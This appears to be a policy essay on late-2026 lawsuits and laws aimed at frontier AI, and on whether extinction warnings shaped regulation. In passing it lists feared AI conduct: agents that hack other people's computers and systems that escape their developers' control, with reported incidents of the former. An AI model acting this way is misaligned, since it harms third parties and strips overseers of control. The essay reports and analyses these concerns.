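On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) lists Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Heat Initiative, a children's online safety group, among the plaintiffs. The nonprofits are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community.

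They object to five practices in particular, according to Bot Mutiny:

- having AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Much of the evidence consists of the executives' own statements. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's 2023 remark about "civilization destruction". They also quote Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

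Such statements can help a plaintiff. Courts generally allow a defendant's own words as evidence against it, and a company that predicted a danger can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. But the statements don't prove that the danger is real. Altman made his remark months before he co-founded OpenAI, so it can't be evidence about any of the company's products. Amodei's figure covers a much wider range of bad outcomes than extinction, and no published calculation supports it.

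The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence because they happened. They are a much stronger basis for a court order against agents that attack other people's computers than for a ban on superintelligence. The plaintiffs may realise this, since the headline of their press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

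The nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property. Its supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spends resources responding to a threat to its mission, not counting the cost of the lawsuit. This is probably why the plaintiffs claim, according to Swenson, that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. The claim is also a rare first-hand report of the kind of distraction critics worry about. But it is weak evidence, because the plaintiffs had a legal reason to make it and they blame the companies' products rather than the warnings.

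A judge may be reluctant to use a general law about business practices to halt an entire industry when the legislature has just passed SB 53, which permits the same development on certain conditions. But courts have stretched nuisance law before. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was harmful.

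If the suit succeeds, or just becomes expensive, company lawyers will have a good reason to tell executives to stop discussing catastrophe in public. That would be bad for everyone, including the plaintiffs, who rely on such statements. SB 53's whistleblower protections for employees would then matter more.

State lawsuits have combined the two concerns more cautiously. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over near-term harms, including self-harm, violence and addiction among young users. Its complaint accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting speed to market ahead of safety, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state also asked the court to bar OpenAI from collecting children's data without notice, according to the privacy group EPIC.

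In September Florida went further and asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that the motion is still pending and that OpenAI said after the filing it had paused training its most capable models. The eight states that sued in October, mainly over harm to chatbot users, also want the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. In these cases, states are using lawsuits over harm to teenagers to address the more speculative danger as well.

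### Did the warnings produce the frontier laws?

The path from the extinction warnings of 2023 to California's SB 53 is fairly clear. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them answerable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then asked a group of experts for advice. They wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 put several of its recommendations into law a year after the veto. New York's legislators passed their version in the same period, and Illinois followed.

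The warnings of autumn 2026 can't have had the same effect, since all three governors had signed by July. At most, they influenced what politicians proposed next. The link to Sanders's bill is easy to trace. When he announced his plans the day after Coxon's posts, he wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger, Fortune reported. But Sanders had already been calling for AI regulation, so Coxon may have affected the bill's timing more than its content.

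Other causes could have produced laws on frontier AI without warnings of extinction. ChatGPT made millions of people aware of AI within months, and Congress's failure to act left room for the states. Legislators could also have worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks for ordinary security reasons. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before the warnings, although it added most of the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

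The warnings were also not enough on their own to produce legislation. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, and its government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but Parliament had not passed such a law by the time American states were adopting theirs. Many other American legislatures heard the same warnings and did nothing about frontier models. Most likely, the warnings gave a few determined legislators and campaign groups an issue to pursue and allies to work with. Without the warnings, California would probably still have regulated AI, but it might not have written a clause about models that evade human control.

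### Did they serve the companies' interests?

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain too much influence over their regulator. Critics have described two ways this could happen in AI. Companies might use fear of extinction to get rules that only large firms can afford to follow, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested in October 2023. Or they might supply so much of the expertise that officials come to see the problem as the companies do. The House of Lords committee was worried about this and recommended safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink".

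The evidence for the first route is weak. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a licensing agency, which could have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, but Congress never created one. The state laws exempt small developers from their main duties. Large companies also fought many of the proposals, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted such laws to protect them from competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while its leaders were publicly calling for regulation. In 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature.

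Anthropic is a partial exception. It supported SB 53 and gave SB 1047 qualified approval after amendments. This fits its stated concern about catastrophe, but Anthropic also loses little from a law requiring a safety framework because it already publishes one.

There is better evidence that the companies have kept the rules light. Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, and a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties. The White House accord was lighter still. Rugaber and colleagues found that companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. Amodei, who wants to slow down, signed it, and so did the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The accord can't have demanded much if it suited people with such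 different aims.

But mild rules show that lobbying worked, and it is much less clear that extinction warnings helped. Warnings make strict regulation look more reasonable. They have also given opponents material for the San Francisco lawsuit and for a separate one mentioned by Bot Mutiny. The second suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competition law is a good check on this kind of self-interest, because rivals who slow down together may be protecting the public, their profits or both.

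Capture can also happen between countries. To keep rich countries and their companies from writing everyone's rules, Gwagwa and Mollema want governments to agree on AI's main benefits and harms and on how to coordinate their laws. The membership of the early talks supports their worry. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. His four priorities there were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). A wider group of countries would probably give more weight to the last three than the frontier developers' home countries have.

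### Did they displace near-term protections?

The clearest case of one concern displacing the other is Britain's AI Security Institute. The government told it to study the most serious risks and ruled out a focus on bias, an explicit choice between the two concerns within one budget. However, the institute also got a new team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include AI-made images of child abuse, and in 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent. The government seems to have excluded bias for political as well as practical reasons, since it mentioned bias together with freedom of speech.

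Neither the EU's delay nor a similar one in Colorado shows that anyone postponed a protection in order to work on extinction risk. EU legislators did postpone protections for job applicants and not the duties for frontier models, which fits the displacement claim, but the reasons they gave were cost, competitiveness and missing standards. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and legislators postponed it in 2025 after businesses and the governor called it too burdensome.

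California offers a stronger test, because the same governor decided on bills about catastrophic risk and near-term harms within weeks. Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, on chatbots, on 13 October. He vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots and a bill to limit the use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers, saying both were too broad. He had given similar reasons for vetoing SB 1047. His reluctance to burden an important local industry hindered both kinds of bill.

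New York and Illinois have also passed both frontier laws and near-term protections. States with frontier laws appear to have more near-term protections than similar states, whereas they should have fewer if frontier laws took the place of those protections. This must be partly because active legislatures regulate more of everything, so it doesn't show that frontier laws encourage other AI laws. Comparing enacted laws also misses any bills that legislators never wrote because their staff were busy with something else.

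At the federal level, the biggest threat to near-term protections has come from people who reject extinction warnings. When Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order, which covered both discrimination and the testing of powerful models. That December, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered obstacles to American dominance, and he singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. He also told officials to draft a national law that would override state laws but spare child-safety rules. He made no such exception for rules on hiring bias or catastrophic risk.
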